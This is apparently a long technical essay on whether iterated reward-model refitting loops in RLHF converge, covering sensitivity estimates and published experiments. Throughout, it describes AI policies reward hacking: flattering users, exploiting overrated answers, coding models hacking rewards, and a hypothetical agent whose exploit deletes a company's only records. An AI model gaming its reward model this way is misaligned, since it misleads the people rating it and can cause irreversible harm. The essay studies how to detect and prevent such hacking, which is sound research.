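A GAN's generator usually takes only a small step before the discriminator responds. In Mescheder and colleagues' analysis of the xy game, if the first player takes n steps of size η for each step by the second, play stays bounded only while n is at most about 4/η². At η = 0.1 the limit is 400 steps, and beyond it the players spiral outwards even though they take turns.

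A policy that trains to completion against each reward model is closer to Chi and colleagues' frozen run than to their successful one. It may also search more aggressively than an image generator. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies specifically to find poor answers that reward models overrate, and the policies reliably found them for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

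Developers can update the proxy more often when its training signal is automatic. *Cooper* (2025), for example, trains the policy and the reward model together and reports less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model. Human reviewers can't label new outputs after every step. Hacking in Beigi and colleagues' coding model rose sharply within a few dozen steps, so a developer who collected new judgments every few hundred steps could miss the entire rise.

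## Can sensitivity be measured in a deployed system?

The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to deploy two models, measure how far apart the resulting data are, and divide by the distance between the models. If the models are 0.1 apart and the data shift by 0.02, the estimate is 0.2. Another pair from the same system might be 0.01 apart but lie on either side of a tipping point, so that the data shift by 0.5 and the estimate is 50. Since ε is the largest ratio over all pairs, each estimate is only a lower bound. An estimate of γ/β or more therefore shows that the convergence theorem doesn't apply, but low estimates can't show that it does, however many pairs are tested.

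According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, nobody seems to have built a dataset by recording how data change across successive real deployments. Such a dataset would cover only the models the developer tried, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Responders also need time to adapt. Traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, but loan applicants can take years to work out a new scoring rule, and the lender may wait years more to see who defaults.

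A lender could randomly assign applicants to two models at the same time, so a recession would affect both groups equally. This works less well when responders affect each other. If a navigation service tested two models at once, drivers following one would crowd roads the other had predicted to be empty. An AI policy is easier to test, because its developer can train separate copies against each model from the same starting point.

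### Is it a jump or a steep slope?

If the estimate keeps growing as the two models get closer together, the distribution map probably jumps somewhere between them. In the compliment loop, the developer could compare two reward models, one scoring the compliment slightly above the tipping point of ½ and the other equally far below it. Dividing the change in the share of compliments by the gap between the scores gives:

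| Gap | κ = 2 | κ = 100 | κ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1,000 |

At a gap of 0.1, the policy with κ = 100 looks almost the same as a perfect optimizer. As the gap shrinks, the policy's estimated sensitivity levels off at its true value of 25, while the perfect optimizer's estimate grows without limit.

The developer has to find the tipping point first. If two models are 0.01 apart and lie at random between 0 and 1, the chance that they straddle a given tipping point is only about 1%. The developer can search more efficiently by starting with a wide gap that produces a large shift, then deploying the model halfway between. The shift across the whole gap can't exceed the sum of the shifts across its halves, so at least one half has a ratio of shift to gap as high as the whole. Halving the gap seven times, keeping the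 half with the higher ratio each time, narrows it from 0.1 to less than 0.001. However, this search covers only models on the line between the first two, and a reward model could change in many other directions.

A refitting loop also produces pairs of models without any extra experiment, since each refit is a new deployment. But these pairs can understate the sensitivity. At κ = 8, the compliment loop ends up alternating between 0.02 and 0.98, so the model and the average rating both move by 0.96 each round. The ratio of these changes is 1, although the true sensitivity is 2. In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, refits alternate between 0 and 1, and the ratio is again 1, although the true sensitivity is infinite.

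### How much data does it take?

The finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses a sample size of roughly (1/(εδ))ᵐ for data with m dimensions. This is also a rough estimate of how many samples it takes to detect a shift, because εδ is the most that the data can move between two models δ apart. Large jumps are therefore much easier to detect than mild responses. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 1,000 samples, while detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about 10¹⁷.

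Finite samples also exaggerate the Wasserstein distance, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. With ten dimensions and a million points in each sample, the measured distance can be around 0.25 even if the distribution hasn't changed. Dividing by a gap of 0.01 between the models gives an apparent sensitivity of 25, and dividing by 0.001 gives 250, which looks like a jump in the distribution. To check for this, the developer should also compare two samples collected under the same model.

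Following the same individuals can avoid much of this difficulty. The average distance that individuals move is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. For a lower limit, the developer can take any quantity that changes by at most one unit when a data point moves one unit, and measure how far its average changes. The sampling error in both limits shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions. If every applicant shifts by 0.2 in the same direction, both limits can equal 0.2, but if applicants swap features with each other, the upper limit may be large although the distribution hasn't changed.

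In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) used German employment records and found that, of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. They treat this 3% as the share who responded to a model's predictions, and use it to bound how much worse a refitted model could do on new people than on its training data. The bound is about 0.3 units of logistic loss, with 95% confidence.

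They present this as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. Many of the changes would presumably have happened without any model. They also don't measure ε, but set it equal to the 3% share. If changing a model by 0.01 moved 3% of people by one unit each in the same direction, the sensitivity would be at least 3, not 0.03. The calculation also understates the sampling error, because it uses a square root where their lemma gives a fourth root for the four dimensions they assume. The fourth root would raise that part of the limit from about 0.02 to 0.2.

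Testing on a small group first may not solve the problem either. In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues consider, the sample makes the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a new routing app's advice while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the reverse. A pilot in San Francisco would give the wrong direction and size for the response.

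### Assuming a shape for the response

Developers need far less data to measure sensitivity if they assume that responses follow a simple formula. Miller and colleagues study location-scale families, in which the deployed model shifts and stretches a fixed distribution. In the simplest version, every data point moves by μθ, where μ is a matrix that the developer can estimate by regression. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which μ stretches any change in θ. Miller and colleagues also show that for some of these families the loss after adaptation is convex however strong the response is, so the developer can look for the performative optimum directly instead of refitting.

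The assumption can also hide a jump. Suppose a developer deploys predictions of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 in the threshold example and observes outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A straight line fitted to these points has a slope of −1.2 and explains 90% of the variation. The developer might conclude that the sensitivity is 1.2, only slightly above the bound, and that a little damping would solve the problem.

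*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for refitted models. Each refit inherits the previous refit's random error, multiplied by the slope of the refit map. With one parameter and a constant slope, the variance levels off at 1.3 times that of a single refit if the slope is 0.5, and at 5.3 times if it is 0.9. So a developer who could run the same loop many times could estimate the slope from how much the results vary.

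Zhang and colleagues fit a parametric family of distribution maps to data from one run and estimate the slope from the fitted map. They prove that the resulting variance is correct if the family includes the true map. They also assume that ε is below the convergence bound, so their intervals can't be used to test whether it is.

### Learning what responses cost

Another approach is to estimate the costs that limit how much people respond. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people choose from a finite list of actions by weighing a known benefit against a private cost. The developer deploys several models, records how many people choose each action, and uses these counts to estimate how the costs are distributed.

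The running example is an employer who hires people with test scores above a threshold. Workers can pay to acquire a skill that raises their chance of passing. If the job is worth 10 and the skill raises that chance by 30 percentage points, the incentive to acquire it is 3, and workers whose cost is below 3 do so. Suppose they make up 40% of workers, and a different threshold raises the incentive to 4 and the share to 60%. Then a fifth of workers must have costs between 3 and 4. If those costs are evenly spread, the share rises smoothly with the incentive. If they are all 3.5, the whole group switches at once when the incentive passes 3.5. The employer can find out which is true only through further deployments with incentives between 3 and 4, but now has to search over only one number, the incentive, instead of all the model's parameters.

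The method allows people with the same features to respond differently, because it treats costs as random. Bracale and colleagues also show that the estimated costs absorb errors in the assumed benefit, as long as people choose an action more often when its assumed benefit rises relative to those of the other actions. But the method requires that the deployed model affect the data only by changing which actions people choose, and researchers must know what each action produces or have enough data to estimate it.

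A similar calculation works for an AI policy, whose developer knows the benefit exactly because it is the reward model's score. Suppose a refit lowers the citation score by 0.02 for the chatbot that chooses between citations and flattery, and the share of citations falls from 73% to 27%. In the softmax model, the log odds change by κ times the change in the score difference. Here they fall by about 2, so κ is about 100. The developer can then predict how sharply the policy would react at other ties between known habits, if training has run long enough to bring the policy close to the softmax form.

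### Testing a reward model and its policy

For an AI loop, it may be better to measure how refitting responds to a small change in the reward model than to estimate ε. The developer trains several copies of the policy against the current reward model and several against a slightly altered one, all from the same checkpoint. Comparing the policies' outputs on the same prompts gives an estimate of sensitivity, as in the blending experiment suggested earlier. People then judge the outputs, and the developer refits a reward model on each set of judgments and compares the new models' scores on a fixed set of answers. This comparison leaves out changes in the outputs that don't affect refitting, and it doesn't require a Wasserstein distance.

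Suppose the root-mean-square difference in score is 0.02 between the two deployed reward models and 0.05 between their refits. If repeating the process with the same reward model produces refits that differ by 0.03, some of the 0.05 is noise. The squares of independent errors add, so the real difference between the refits is about √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04, twice the original difference. One round of refitting can therefore push these models apart, although the loop might still converge over several rounds.

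The direction of the change matters too. Suppose the altered copy scores an exploit 0.02 higher. If the exploit's refitted score is then 0.04 lower, the loop overshoots, and damping should help. If the refitted score is 0.04 higher, the loop drifts, and damping won't stop it.

Training reward models that differ only in their seed is a convenient way to get small, realistic alterations. The developer should compare the models' scores rather than their weights, and the measured sensitivity depends on which answers are scored. Two reward models' scores might differ by at most 0.01 on ordinary answers but be 0.9 and 0.2 on a rare exploit. If one of the policies trained on them uses the exploit on 60% of prompts and the other never does, dividing 0.6 by 0.01 gives a sensitivity of 60. Dividing by the largest difference in scores, 0.7, gives a sensitivity below 1. The gap between the policies may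 therefore come from the large difference in how the reward models scored the exploit rather than from high sensitivity to a small change.

All these methods measure responses that the policy can already produce. If none of 10,000 outputs from the original model contains a particular exploit, the developer can be 95% confident that the exploit occurs in fewer than 0.03% of outputs. But if the exploit scores 0.5 higher than everything else, optimization at κ = 20 multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which would raise its share of outputs from 0.03% to 87%. Adversarial policies like those of Bukharin and colleagues can uncover some exploits before deployment, but a more capable policy may still find others that no responder has found before and that past data therefore can't include.

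## Do refitting loops work in practice despite violating the conditions?

Refitting loops often work outside the theorem's conditions, at least for a few rounds. The credit simulation published with the theorem converged at response strengths that the theorem doesn't cover. Small language models have improved over four or five rounds of reward-model retraining, although nobody had shown that those loops met the conditions. One loop broke down in its second round, but apparently not because the policy reacted too sharply.

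### The theorem's own simulation

Perdomo and colleagues built their simulated bank from 18,357 records in a public credit dataset, 45% of which belonged to people who had defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. A penalty on large weights set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Their β was at least 2, so the theorem's limit on ε was at most 0.027. Only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was below that limit. With their step size, the limit on ε for gradient descent was at most about 0.007, and all the values they tried exceeded it.

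Gradient descent still converged at the small values, so the theorem's limit doesn't show where divergence begins.

A smaller version of the bank's problem shows how loose the limit can be. Suppose each applicant has one feature, which is +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest. The default rate is 70% at +1 and 30% at −1. The bank fits a single weight θ with the same penalty and no constant term, and every applicant then lowers the feature by εθ. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weight by at most 1.10, so the theorem guarantees convergence for ε below about 0.05. The loop converges for ε up to about 3, 60 times the limit. At ε = 2, the successive weights are 0.68, 0.27, 0.56, 0.34 and 0.50, and they converge to 0.43. At ε = 10, they eventually alternate between about 0.66 and 0.02.

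The factor of 60 comes from two worst-case constants. The theorem relies only on the curvature that the penalty guarantees, but the loss's actual curvature near the stable point at ε = 3 is almost ten times as large. The theorem also assumes that every applicant's move changes the slope as much as the worst applicant's would. In practice the average change is about a sixth of that, partly because some applicants' effects cancel out.

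Refitting against a strong optimizer may leave much less slack. The compliment loop had none, because the response was steepest at the stable point. That may be common when people tire of an exploit as it spreads. Refitting lowers the exploit's score when the policy overuses it and raises the score when the policy stops, so the stable point lies close to a tie, where a softmax policy is most sensitive to score changes. For example, with κ = 100 and plain answers scoring 0.9, the stable score for compliments is 0.88, and a small error there grows about tenfold with each refit. An exploit that people always dislike need not have this effect, because its score can fall well below the score of plain answers and stay there.

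### Four rounds with a reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi alternated between training a reward model and training a policy for four rounds. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human reviewers, compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on those comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

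The best version trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original state every time. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, though a small one remained after the fourth. Policies that had moved furthest from the original, with a KL divergence above about 200, fell to negative gold scores in the first round but still had positive scores by the fourth. Training each reward model on only the latest comparisons, which is closest to textbook refitting, also improved on the first round, but by less.

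The loop failed when the researchers kept training the same policy instead of restarting it. The policy overoptimized in the first round and again in the second, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that combined the comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy improved every round. The researchers also tried starting each round at a point between the previous round's starting policy and its final one. This improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely didn't recover.

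Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy had narrowed to fewer kinds of answer. If they are right, the loop probably failed because the policy was too insensitive to refits. By the covariance formula, a policy whose answers vary little also changes little when their scores change. This is nearly the opposite of the objector's worry that the policy would be too sensitive.

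These experiments don't show a loop alternating between exploits, but the published averages couldn't reveal one. A chatbot that switched from citations to flattery and back might get the same gold score every round.

### Five rounds on the same judgments

A developer can also refit a reward model without collecting new judgments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) weights each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to write the two answers, relative to the original policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the full weight is 3 × 2 = 6. This weighting focuses the reward model on answers like those the policy now gives.

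The main test was on summaries of Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model in place of people. The win rate is how often that model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. For a one-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 59.7% after ordinary training with one reward model to 68.6% with two successive reward models, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. That run used one seed, and the gains seem to have levelled off by the fifth round. Over three seeds, the win rate averaged 62.9% with ordinary training and 73.6% with three reward models. The method also raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy from 64.9% to 79.8%.

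Refitting may explain only part of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round. When they did this but kept the first reward model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, about one percentage point below the result with two reward models. This comparison also used one seed, so that difference could be noise.

The loop was also heavily damped. Full weights vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to reduce the variation. Under their formula, a pair of answers that has become 10⁴³ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight, and no pair's weight rises by more than 0.3%. Successive reward models therefore trained on almost the same data. Reweighting also cannot teach the reward model to penalize an exploit that never appears in the original answers.

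Retraining the reward model after every 10,000 policy samples gave worse results than retraining it after every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause was the value network, which estimates how much reward the policy should expect. They reset this network with each new reward model, and it was inaccurate at first after each reset, so frequent retraining may have left the policy learning from poor estimates much of the time.

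### When refitting confirms a mistake

A loop can also settle quickly on bad answers. Suppose a reward model can score answers only in proportion to their length x, which runs from 0 to 1, while people rate them x(1.2 − x). People's ratings peak at 0.36 for a length of 0.6 and fall to 0.2 at full length. A reward model trained on short answers scores longer ones higher, so the policy starts writing answers of length 1. People rate these 0.2, so the refitted model scores answers at 0.2 times their length, which exactly matches the ratings it was fitted to. Longer answers still score higher, so the policy doesn't change. The loop has converged after one refit, but people rate its answers little more than half as highly as the best possible ones.

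*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this kind of failure *alignment collapse*. The policy moves into a region that the reward model overrates, and the data it produces there reinforce the error instead of correcting it. In the paper's experiments with small neural networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, as in the length example.

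They trace the failure to a term that standard training leaves out: the effect of people's judgment of an answer on the next reward model. A policy that looked ahead would take this effect into account along with the answer's current score. With squared error, and for an answer typical of the policy, the missing term is negative if the reward model overrates the answer, because judging it lowers future scores. In the length example, a policy that looked ahead would maximize the score its answers eventually receive, x(1.2 − x), by choosing a length of 0.6.

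Gauthier and colleagues add an approximation of the missing term as a penalty during training. They report that this prevented collapse in small simulations and gave better-aligned responses than standard iterated training with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters. The remedy depends on accurate ratings, as the convergence theorems do in practice. If people overrate flattery, a policy that looks ahead will plan to flatter them.

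This failure can occur even when the sensitivity bound holds. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, and in the length example the policy doesn't react to the refit at all. A developer who checked the theorem's conditions near that stable point would find no violation.

### Do a few good rounds answer the objection?

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the bank example shows that the difference can be large. Whether a loop is good enough because it stays within certain limits depends on the limits. Scores that run from 0 to 1 never leave that range, even in the compliment loop at κ = 8, where the chatbot compliments almost everybody in every second round. A useful limit has to apply to the policy's behaviour in the worst round. The reward-model experiments mostly report average quality, so their results don't establish whether a loop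 meets such a limit.

The objector can reply that these loops ran for only a few rounds, with weak optimizers held back by KL penalties. The number of rounds matters if a loop is only slightly unstable. At κ = 5, the compliment loop never settles, but if it starts 0.01 from the stable point, it is still only 0.03 away after five refits, which is too small to notice in an experiment with ordinary noise. When the loop is strongly unstable, at κ = 100, the same initial error grows to about a quarter of the whole range after one refit, so four rounds would be enough to reveal the instability if the experimenters recorded how often the policy used each exploit.

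The objection about KL penalties applies poorly to Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Their penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy that moved a KL divergence of 200 from its starting point lost only 0.02 in reward. The penalty didn't prevent severe overoptimization in the first round, and refitting still helped afterwards. Ackermann and colleagues used penalties hundreds of times larger, so the objection fits their results better. A large KL divergence doesn't show that an optimizer is capable, though, because a small model can move far from its starting point by repeating itself.

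The more serious gap is the limited capability of the models tested. The largest policy in these refitting experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the one in Wolf and colleagues' loop had 410 million. Models that small probably can't invent many distinct exploits, so a few rounds of correction may cover most of what they can do. A stronger coding agent might find a new exploit after every patch. We can't infer from these experiments whether it would eventually run out, or how quickly.

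The restarts also matter because they discarded whatever exploits the policy had learned in each round, along with its genuine improvements. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that restarting limits how far the policy can progress. A developer who has spent months training an agent may be unwilling to discard that work after every refit. If training continues from the existing agent, the failed version of Wolf and colleagues' loop is a closer comparison than the successful one.

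The evidence favours the view that refitting loops work in practice when the policy is small and restarts each round, and the reward model keeps old comparisons. There is too little evidence to tell whether they work when a capable policy keeps training from one round to the next.

### Following a target without reaching it

A refitting loop that never settles can still be guaranteed to stay close to a moving stable point. Mixing in a share α of data that the model can't influence lowers the contraction factor from ρ to r = (1 − α)ρ. Lee and Zrnic also let this outside data change over time, which moves the stable point.

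If it moves by Δ each round, the model's distance from it levels off at Δ/(1 − r) or less. With Δ = 0.1, the model ends up at most 0.2 behind when r is 0.5, and at most 1 behind when r is 0.9. More generally, Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss compared with deploying each round's stable model. It is at most

L/(1 − r) × (starting distance + total distance the stable point travels),

where L is the most that a model's loss, on the data it brings in, changes for each unit of change in its parameters. With changing shares, r uses the smallest α.

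One experiment simulated a lender using data on 30,000 credit card customers. Some applicants changed their features to improve their scores, while a second group ignored the model. When the second group's average features changed at random every round, refitting did better if that group's share of the data shrank quickly. When those features stayed fixed, refitting did better if the group kept a large share. Unresponsive data can therefore make a loop more or less stable, depending on whether the data change for other reasons. The experiment used only one fairly mild response strength, so it provides little evidence about strong optimizers.

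The guarantee still requires r to be below 1, so it covers a loop that never settles because the world keeps changing, but not one where the responder overreacts. It also requires that the outside data not depend on the deployed model, but a policy finds new exploits by optimizing against that model. Lee and Zrnic suggest applying their definitions to any distribution map that changes over time, which could include a policy that keeps learning, but leave that case to future work.

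The lender can instead follow the performative optimum by testing altered models, as Zrnic and colleagues' method does, but comparing two in each round, perhaps on two halves of the population. The loss after people react must again be convex. Even if the optimum stays still, the guaranteed average excess loss falls only in proportion to d/√T for d parameters and T rounds. With 17 parameters, the lender would need about 3 million rounds to bring that guarantee down to 0.01, ignoring constants.

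### Harm that a later round can't undo

A refitting loop can have low average loss and still have dangerous rounds. Suppose a new exploit moves the stable point by 1 every 20 rounds, and each refit halves the model's distance from it. The distances after each move are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which average about 0.1 over the 20 rounds. But in the first round after every move, the model is 1 unit away, however well it did before.

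The average may be the right measure for flattery, but it isn't for an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its records. Suppose each round in which the policy uses a dangerous exploit carries a 2% chance of such a loss. If one refit removes the exploit for good, the total risk is 2%. If the loop alternates for 50 rounds and the policy uses the exploit in half of them, the chance of at least one loss is about 40%.

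Permanent harm also breaks the theorem's assumption that redeploying a model brings back the same data. Once the records are gone, returning to last month's reward model doesn't restore the conditions under which it worked.

A developer can reduce this risk by running the refitting loop before release, in an environment where the policy can't affect anyone outside it. Temporary exploits then mainly waste reviewers' time and computing power. As with GANs, a loop that cycles is then tolerable if the developer can reliably tell which rounds were good. After release, every round that can do permanent harm has to be safe when it begins.
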